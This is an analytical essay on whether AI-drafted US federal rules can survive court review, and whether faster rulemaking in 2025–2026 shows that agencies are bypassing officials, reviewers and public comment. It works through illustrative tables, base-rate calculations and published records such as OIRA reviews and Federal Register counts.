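### Whether AI-drafted rules survive in court

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an American court can strike down a rule that an agency did not reach through reasoning. The agency has to explain its choice, deal with the evidence and answer the important comments. If AI wrote the explanation after officials had decided, or if nobody at the agency read the comments, opponents have clear grounds to challenge the rule. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* reports warnings from former federal officials that courts may overturn such rules, and gives the example of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention using generative AI to analyse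 comments. Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reports similar concerns about the administration's campaign to cut regulations.

The risk depends on what the AI does. Sorting comments by subject resembles work that agencies have long given to software and contractors. But Tech Policy Press argues that the models at the Transportation Department seem set to make the decisions. Justin Ubert, an official there, predicted that humans would eventually just monitor "AI-to-AI interactions". The more decisions an agency leaves to AI, the harder it will be to show a judge that its officials exercised the judgement Congress gave them.

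If this is right, AI could help a government issue rules faster but make it slower to put them into lasting effect. But the warnings are lawyers' forecasts, and there are good reasons to think the courts would be a weaker check than the lawyers suggest. Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, points out that agencies do not acknowledge using AI in particular rules and that AI-written text can pass unnoticed, so challengers may not know which rules to attack on this ground (Legal Theory Blog, *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity*, 2026). The *presumption of regularity* in the title is the courts' habit of assuming that officials did their jobs properly unless there is clear evidence otherwise. Environmental lawyers said in *Feds' Use Of AI In Permitting, Rulemaking Raises Concerns* (Rodriguez, 2025) that details of how agencies use AI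 were hard to get.

A court can still reject a rule for errors on its face, such as citing a study that does not exist, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Those errors should become rarer as models improve. The better-looking justifications Broughel describes would then help the agency, because judges mostly review the written explanation and AI is good at producing thorough ones.

Even a much worse record in court might not deter an agency. Suppose opponents can afford to challenge 20 rules a year.

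| | Rules issued | Challenged | Overturned | Still standing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful drafting by staff | 40 | 20 | 5 | 35 |
| Hasty drafting with AI | 120 | 20 | 15 | 105 |
| Hasty drafting with AI, and opponents use AI too | 120 | 100 | 75 | 45 |

In the second row, opponents win three times as often as in the first, but three times as many rules survive, so an agency can come out ahead with rules that are only "good enough". In the third row, AI has made lawsuits cheaper as well, and the agency gains only ten rules despite its extra output. Much therefore depends on whether the groups that sue can speed up as much as the agencies, and whether judges can hear five times as many cases.

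They also need to know what happened inside the agency. An employee closes Dooling's information gap by describing how the agency wrote a rule, as Transportation Department staff did for ProPublica. An agency that drafts rules with a model and a few trusted people has fewer employees who could do this.

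## Would sudden acceleration show that veto points are being bypassed?

If AI lets a department do without the officials who used to object, fewer people are left who could reveal that this has happened. Outsiders then have to look for signs in what the government does, and the most obvious sign is speed. But sudden acceleration does not by itself show that objectors have been bypassed, because many other things speed a government up, and most of them are probably more common than a bypass.

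### Other reasons for a burst of speed

New presidents usually begin with a burst of orders, so an alarm based on the pace of orders would have gone off within days of Trump's return in January 2025, and for many earlier presidents too. Agencies, by contrast, typically issue rules faster in a president's last year and more slowly in the first year of the next administration, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Reviewing the Second Trump Administration’s First Year with RegStats* (2026). They issued 129 economically significant final rules in 2024 and 44 in 2025. A fair test would therefore compare the pace of orders or rules with the pace at the same point in earlier presidential terms.

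Crises also speed up rulemaking. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) examined major rules, the ones with the largest economic effects, that agencies issued between January 2013 and January 2025 without first publishing a proposal for comment. Agencies issued between two and ten of these a year in ordinary times, and 55 on Covid-19 alone during the pandemic. Congress itself ordered some of these shortcuts when it told the Small Business Administration to write the rules for its emergency loans without the usual notice.

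A friendly legislature can have the same effect in calmer times. The newsletter On EdTech (2026) timed the Education Department's major higher-education rules since 2009, from the first negotiating session with outside representatives to the final rule. A typical rule took about 17 months and the fastest about nine. Then three rules under the second Trump administration took five, six and seven months. Congress had written much of their content into the budget law of 2025 and required them to take effect on 1 July 2026. The department also answered public comments quickly and picked outside negotiators who were inclined to reach a deal. Picking them was a form of alignment, and the veto point remained because they could still have refused to agree. On EdTech's explanation does not involve AI.

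Sometimes announcements of policy change accelerate but policy change itself does not. The White House reported 129 deregulatory actions for every new regulation in the first eight months of Trump's second term. George Washington University researchers checked this figure and concluded that the budget office's regulatory reviewers had "gamed" the method, according to Government Executive's *Experts say Trump inflated his deregulation numbers* (2026). The reviewers counted only significant rules as new regulation, but counted withdrawn policy letters, internal documents and rules no longer in effect as deregulation.

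Meanwhile, one of the administration's most important repeals, the EPA's revocation of its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, was running late. The EPA planned to finish it in September 2025, but the final rule did not reach the White House for review until 7 January 2026, according to Capstone. E&E News' *White House sets new deadlines for Trump’s deregulatory agenda* reported that the shorter limits on White House reviews came while agencies were missing existing deadlines.

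Greater capacity is the hardest cause to distinguish from a bypass, because AI could produce either. The Regulatory Review's *Speeding Up the Deregulatory Process* (2025) reports that Jeffrey Clark, then acting head of OIRA, the office that carries out those reviews, justified the shorter limits by complaining of the "ossification of the regulatory process". He could have meant slow paperwork or people who object, and both take up the same officials' time.

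### Routine and contested decisions

Comparing contested decisions with uncontested ones is one way to tell whether decisions sped up because the government's capacity grew or because constraints on it weakened. Better drafting tools should speed up both kinds of decision. Bypassing veto points should mainly speed up the contested ones, because nobody was holding up the others.

In this invented example, a department takes 40 days to draft any decision. Other officials clear a routine decision in 20 days and a contested one in 60. Outside review then takes 30 days for a routine decision and 100 for a contested one.

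| What changes | Routine decision (days) | Contested decision (days) | Gap (days) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 40 + 20 + 30 = 90 | 40 + 60 + 100 = 200 | 110 |
| AI cuts drafting to 5 days | 5 + 20 + 30 = 55 | 5 + 60 + 100 = 165 | 110 |
| AI cuts drafting, and the department bypasses most of contested clearance | 5 + 20 + 30 = 55 | 5 + 10 + 100 = 115 | 60 |

If the department makes equal numbers of each kind of decision, faster drafting alone cuts the average from 145 days to 110. That 24% drop could easily be mistaken for a sign that veto points are being bypassed, although everyone who could object before can still object. The gap between the two kinds of decision stays at 110 days, because both became 35 days faster. It shrinks only when contested clearance falls from 60 days to 10.

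The comparison has to be in days rather than ratios. Before AI, the contested decision took 2.2 times as long as the routine one. Faster drafting raises the ratio to 3, and adding the bypass lowers it to 2.1. Someone who compared only the first and last ratios would conclude that almost nothing had changed.

A researcher also has to sort the decisions by something the department cannot change during the process, such as their subject. If "contested" meant that an official had objected during clearance, a department that stopped asking officials would have no contested decisions, and the comparison could not show that it was bypassing them.

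**When AI speeds up clearance.** The gap can also shrink without a bypass. Suppose AI summarises the evidence for the clearing officials, who then work twice as fast. Routine clearance falls from 20 days to 10 and contested clearance from 60 to 30. The totals become 45 and 135 days, and the gap narrows from 110 to 90, although every official still reads the draft and can still refuse it. If the tools helped more with long contested files than with short routine ones, the gap could fall to 60, as it did with the bypass, and nobody could tell the two cases apart by measuring time alone.

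The share of proposals that officials block or amend would help distinguish faster review from a bypass. Suppose that clearance used to block 15 of every 100 contested proposals and amend another 50. If officials are only reading faster, those figures should stay roughly the same. If the department is going round them, the figures should drop sharply, perhaps to two and ten. The evidence for a bypass is therefore a narrower gap together with a lower share of proposals blocked or amended.

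The share could fall without any bypass, either because AI drafts contain fewer legal mistakes for officials to correct or because departments have learned what officials will refuse and no longer propose it. It could also stay high during a partial bypass if the proposals became more extreme. And the numbers may be small. If a department makes 40 contested proposals a year and officials block six in one year and two in the next, the fall could easily be due to chance.

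Drafts blocked inside the government rarely become public, but amendments made after a proposal do. Andrew Leahey, a law professor at Drexel University, built a database that breaks American rules into single duties, such as "the operator must inspect the equipment". His paper *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule* reports that, in 954 pairs of proposed and final rules, only 32% of the proposed duties survived in recognisable form. About 13,700 disappeared, about 2,050 survived in modified form, and the final rules added about 6,700 new ones.

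A sudden rise in that survival rate for contested rules would suggest that comments and reviewers were changing the rules less. Each agency would need its own baseline, since the rate is 57% at the Treasury and 19% at the Interior Department. A bigger problem is that the method tracks wording, so an agency that had an AI rephrase every sentence between the proposal and the final rule would get a low survival rate even if it had ignored every comment.

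### How often the alarm would be wrong

Even if sudden acceleration is a fairly good sign that a veto point is being bypassed, it will usually be a false alarm when bypasses are rare. Suppose a government bypasses a veto point in 5% of periods, and policymaking suddenly accelerates in 80% of those periods and 20% of the others. Only about 17% of the periods with sudden acceleration would then involve a bypass.

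Out of 1,000 periods, 50 contain a bypass and the alarm catches 40 of them. The other 950 do not, and the alarm sounds in 190 of those. It therefore sounds 230 times and is right 40 times, which is about 17%:

0.05 × 0.80 / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.20) = 0.04 / 0.23 ≈ 0.17

So the alarm raises the estimated chance of a bypass from 5% to 17%, which is a reason to look further but a poor basis for an accusation. The result depends heavily on two of the three assumptions:

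| Share of periods with a bypass | False-alarm rate | Chance that an alarm is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 20% | 17% |
| 20% | 20% | 50% |
| 5% | 5% | 46% |
| 5% | 1% | 81% |

Nobody knows the share of periods with a bypass. Someone who takes the Transportation Department's talk of "flooding the zone" seriously might well start with an estimate above 5%. The false-alarm rate is easier to think about, and 20% may be too low. A yearly alarm that went off in the first year of every American presidential term would go off in a quarter of all years, and wars, pandemics or new software could set it off in others.

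A second test, such as a drop in the share of proposals blocked or amended, helps. Suppose such a drop also occurs in 80% of periods with a bypass and 20% of other periods, and that the two tests err independently. Both would then be positive in 32 of the 50 periods with a bypass and 38 of the other 950, so the chance of a bypass when both are positive is 46%. In practice the errors would not be independent, because in an emergency reviewers work faster and also let more through, which would make both tests positive without a bypass.

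The absence of an alarm is more informative than an alarm, at least on these numbers. Only ten of the 770 periods without an alarm contain a bypass, so the absence of an alarm lowers the chance of a bypass from 5% to about 1%. But this assumes that the alarm catches 80% of bypasses, and it could catch far fewer for several reasons.

### What the records of 2025 and 2026 show

The United States publishes more material for such a test than most countries. The Federal Register, the government's daily journal, gives the date of every proposed and final rule. OIRA publishes the dates it received each rule and finished reviewing it, along with its decision. Agencies must explain why when they skip public comment, and courts publish their rulings. These records show little sign that agencies were issuing rules faster across the board, though a few kinds of action clearly sped up.

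**Dates in the Federal Register.** FRTracker's *Regulatory Velocity*, a page drawn from Leahey's database, gives a median of 168 days and an average of 206 from proposal to final rule, for 100 rules over a 12-month period. Judging whether 168 days is fast would require earlier figures calculated in the same way. The median also leaves out rules that agencies issued without a proposal, because they have no starting date.

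The number of rules issued is easier to compare than their speed, and it was low. The second Trump administration had issued 43 economically significant final rules by January 2026, against 70 in Joe Biden's first year and 54 in Barack Obama's, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center. These counts don't measure speed directly, because an administration could issue few rules and still issue each one quickly. But if a general bypass had let agencies finish rules in weeks, they would probably have issued more of them.

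A jump in monthly rule counts can easily be a false alarm. Agencies published 234 final rules in October 2026, 136% more than the 99 they published in October 2025. But Leahey (2026) notes in *Recent Rulemakings Reviewed* that a 43-day government shutdown began on 1 October 2025, and calls the comparison "more noise than signal". The 2026 figure is 15% lower than the 275 rules published in October 2024. Counts also vary in ordinary months. Leahey reports that agencies issued 29% more final rules in August 2026 than a year earlier, while Leahey's next monthly count shows a 10% year-on-year drop in September.

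White House reviews of agency rules were barely shorter in 2025 than in 2024. OIRA's records also list whether each review ended with changes to the rule, which is the other half of the test. Ballotpedia's *Completed OIRA review of federal administrative agency rules* gives these outcomes by month, and the table below adds them up from February to December. It leaves out January because new administrations withdraw their predecessors' unfinished rules that month. Agencies withdrew 71 of 100 in January 2025 and 67 of 132 in January 2021.

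| February to December | Reviews finished | Rule changed | Rule withdrawn | Rule unchanged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 (Trump) | 150 | 84% | 5% | 11% |
| 2021 (Biden) | 370 | 88% | 6% | 5% |
| 2024 (Biden) | 509 | 88% | 3% | 4% |
| 2025 (Trump) | 349 | 86% | 4% | 6% |

The remaining few per cent ended for other reasons, such as a court deadline. The share of rules changed or withdrawn during review was almost the same in 2025 as in 2024, so there is no sign that the reviewers had begun approving rules without proper scrutiny. In January 2026 they changed 45 of 52 rules.

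This is less reassuring than it looks. "Changed" covers everything from a corrected date to a rewritten rule, so the share could stay near 88% even if the changes became trivial. Like the length of reviews, the table is better evidence about checks on agencies than about checks on the White House. It also ends just as the Transportation Department was showing its staff what Gemini could draft.

The queue has grown since then. On 5 January 2026, 111 rules and other documents were waiting for review, and in late October OIRA's *Executive Order Review Search Results* showed 173. If the queue stayed at that length, the office would have to finish about 810 reviews a year to keep the average review time at 2025's 78 days. It finished 449 in 2025. Agencies may be sending more drafts, which would fit both the administration's deregulation drive and faster drafting. If AI is speeding up drafting,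 some of the time saved is probably being lost to longer waits for review.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules are a small case in which OIRA review times fell suddenly. Among the finished reviews listed by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), two rules that reached OIRA in July and October 2025 took 211 and 140 days, while two that arrived in late February 2026 took 56 and 68. A later list from the Alliance includes two more rules from that month, which took 31 and 43 days. The commission had also begun to use AI in those months, so the faster reviews might look like evidence that veto points were being bypassed.

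But the reviewers work in the White House, and the commission's AI would not make them faster. The shutdown overlapped with both long reviews, although they still took 168 and about 121 days without counting it. The White House had only started reviewing this commission's rules in 2025, so both sides were new to the process. A list of finished reviews also leaves out any rule that arrived in February and is still under review. Practice, priorities and selection probably explain most of the drop, though the dates can't show how much each contributed.

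An agency can issue a rule without first proposing it for public comment if it finds "good cause", for example in an emergency, or if the rule falls into an exempt category such as grants or military affairs. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, found that agencies skipped notice and comment for about 31% of final rules between 20 January and 31 July 2025. *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026) cites the figure as part of a wider pattern.

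Whether 31% is high depends on the comparison. It looks normal or even low next to the period from 2003 to 2010, when agencies issued 35% of major rules and 44% of other rules without a proposal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking*. It looks like a surge next to GAO's count of 128 such rules among 1,177 major ones, or 11%, from 2013 to the day Trump returned to office in January 2025. Neither comparison is sound, because GAO counted only major rules and only two types of expedited rule.

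Later figures are lower. By Leahey's count, 54 of 281 final rules (19%) took an expedited route in August 2026, and 39 of 216 (18%) did in September. Most of these were temporary rules, and August's 54 contained only 169 duties. Government Executive quotes Katie Tracy of Public Citizen saying that agencies had "rarely" used the good-cause exception before and now use it often. The older figures contradict her claim that its use was rare. She may be right that agencies now use it often for important rules, but nobody seems to have published a count that uses the same definition before and after January 2025.

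The change is clearer in the reasons agencies give. In December 2025 the Justice Department deleted its rules against practices that have a discriminatory effect without taking comments, reasoning that the civil rights law in question concerns federal grants. In April 2025 the Energy Department repealed a limit on water flow from shower heads within a week of an order from the president, and cited that order as its only explanation. Hart-Curran and Kranz found that few agencies have yet followed the White House's advice to skip comment when repealing rules they consider unlawful.

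The repeals by the Justice and Energy departments fit the definition of a bypass better than anything in the timing data, because both departments skipped a review that the law normally requires. Commenters have no veto, but their objections build the record that a court may later use to strike a rule down. People found both cases by reading the rules, and neither depended on AI.

Court rulings should show whether agencies are breaking legal requirements as they speed up, but the evidence is slow and patchy. The federal appeals court in Washington, which hears many challenges to agency rules, takes an average of about 12.7 months to decide one, according to Capstone. Rulings on rules that agencies drafted with AI in 2026 will mostly arrive in 2027 or later.

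Some lawsuits end before a court rules on whether the agency acted lawfully. On 3 July 2025 the EPA delayed the deadlines in an air-pollution rule for steelworks, with immediate effect and without first taking public comment. Environmental groups sued that month, arguing that the agency had no good cause to skip comment. In December the EPA issued a final version after taking comments, and in July 2026 the court dismissed the challenge to the original version because it could no longer offer "meaningful relief". The delay had by then been in force for more than a year, but a count of court defeats would not include it.

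By contrast, a federal court struck down much of a February 2026 rule that cut short most immigration appeals, holding that it did not fit the exceptions the government had claimed. The government has appealed.

A rise in court defeats would also be ambiguous. The government now wins about half of its disputes over what a statute means, down from about 70% before 2024, according to early figures from the GW Regulatory Studies Center. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws, so some of the drop comes from a change in the courts rather than in how agencies behave.

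### The surge in orders and the slowdown

Trump's executive orders are the one clear case of acceleration, but their timing does not fit an explanation based on AI. The pace peaked in the first 100 days of 2025, before most of the AI tools that agencies have described were in use, and fell as those tools spread. Drafting capacity apparently had not been limiting the pace.

The surge did include a real bypass, since the emergency tariffs took effect without the votes in Congress that a tariff normally needs. A warning based on the acceleration in February 2025 would therefore have been correct about one of the administration's most important policies, but the surge would have triggered the same warning without the tariffs. The bypass was evident from the legal basis of the tariff orders, which anyone could read the day they were issued.

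Most of the orders already signed stayed in force, so the slowdown doesn't mean that the missing checks had been restored either. Unlike a new president's opening burst, a bypass made possible by AI should produce a change that starts when the tools arrive, lasts beyond the opening months, and is larger for contested decisions than for routine ones. The public record for 2025 and 2026 shows no such pattern yet, though it is too coarse to rule one out in a single department.

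### How the signal could miss a bypass

So far the main worry has been false alarms. An alarm can also stay silent while a bypass is going on.

A test for sudden acceleration can miss gradual change. Suppose the test flags any quarter in which contested decisions are made 20% faster than in the previous quarter. A department that takes 200 days per decision, and replaces its objectors one at a time as they retire, might cut that time by 2% a month. After three years its decisions would take 97 days, but no quarter would show a drop of more than 6%. Comparing each quarter with a fixed starting year would catch this. Over three years, though, the laws, the staff and perhaps the president will have changed too, so the government could offer many other explanations for the faster decisions.

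The public records cover published rules, but they miss secret or unpublished action such as military operations, intelligence work and most decisions about whom to investigate. Even deregulation now happens largely out of public view. A spokesperson for the White House budget office told Government Executive that the administration had carried out 646 deregulatory actions in 2025, including the removal of policies found only in guidance to staff and industry, and called the result a victory "whether or not it is published in the Federal Register". If a department used AI to rewrite thousands of pages of guidance overnight, the change would not appear in the Federal Register.

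**Governments can manipulate the indicator.** The count of 129 deregulatory actions for every new rule shows that officials will adjust a measure they care about, and review times are just as easy to adjust. An agency can turn one 100-day review into two that average 50 days by withdrawing a rule on day 60 and resubmitting it for another 40 days. A government that wanted to avoid triggering the alarm could make a decision look slower by holding it, once finished, until the usual time had passed.

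An executive could also relabel contested decisions as routine. In October 2026 the Federal Register marked 22 proposed and final rules as significant, down 46% from 41 in October 2024, while the number of final rules fell by only 15%. Agencies may have written smaller rules or become more reluctant to use the label, and we can't tell which from the counts alone.

Governments can also publish less. The law requires a list of planned rules twice a year, which would let researchers date a rule from its first announcement. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Regulatory Costberg is melting* reports that the spring 2025 edition came months late and that none appeared that autumn or the next spring. The institute compiled its own inventory of significant rules from the Federal Register instead. A single list for the whole of 2026 appeared in July, according to the GW Regulatory Studies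 Center's *Trump's 2026 Unified Agenda* (2026). Ordinary disorganisation may explain the gaps, but they make the starting dates harder to trust.

Bypassing a veto point may not make decisions faster, because the law fixes part of the timetable. A rule normally takes effect at least 30 days after publication, and a major rule at least 60. An agency that drafts faster may also use the time it saves to write more rules, each of which then waits longer in the same queue. If the department goes from ten contested decisions a year to 30, but they still take 200 days, the gap in the worked example does not change.

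A government might not want to go faster. Suppose a department has promised a new rule for next June that relaxes brake inspections on freight trains. The department takes its engineers off the work, has an AI write the technical case, and publishes the rule in June. The dates in the Federal Register would be the same as if the engineers had written the case.
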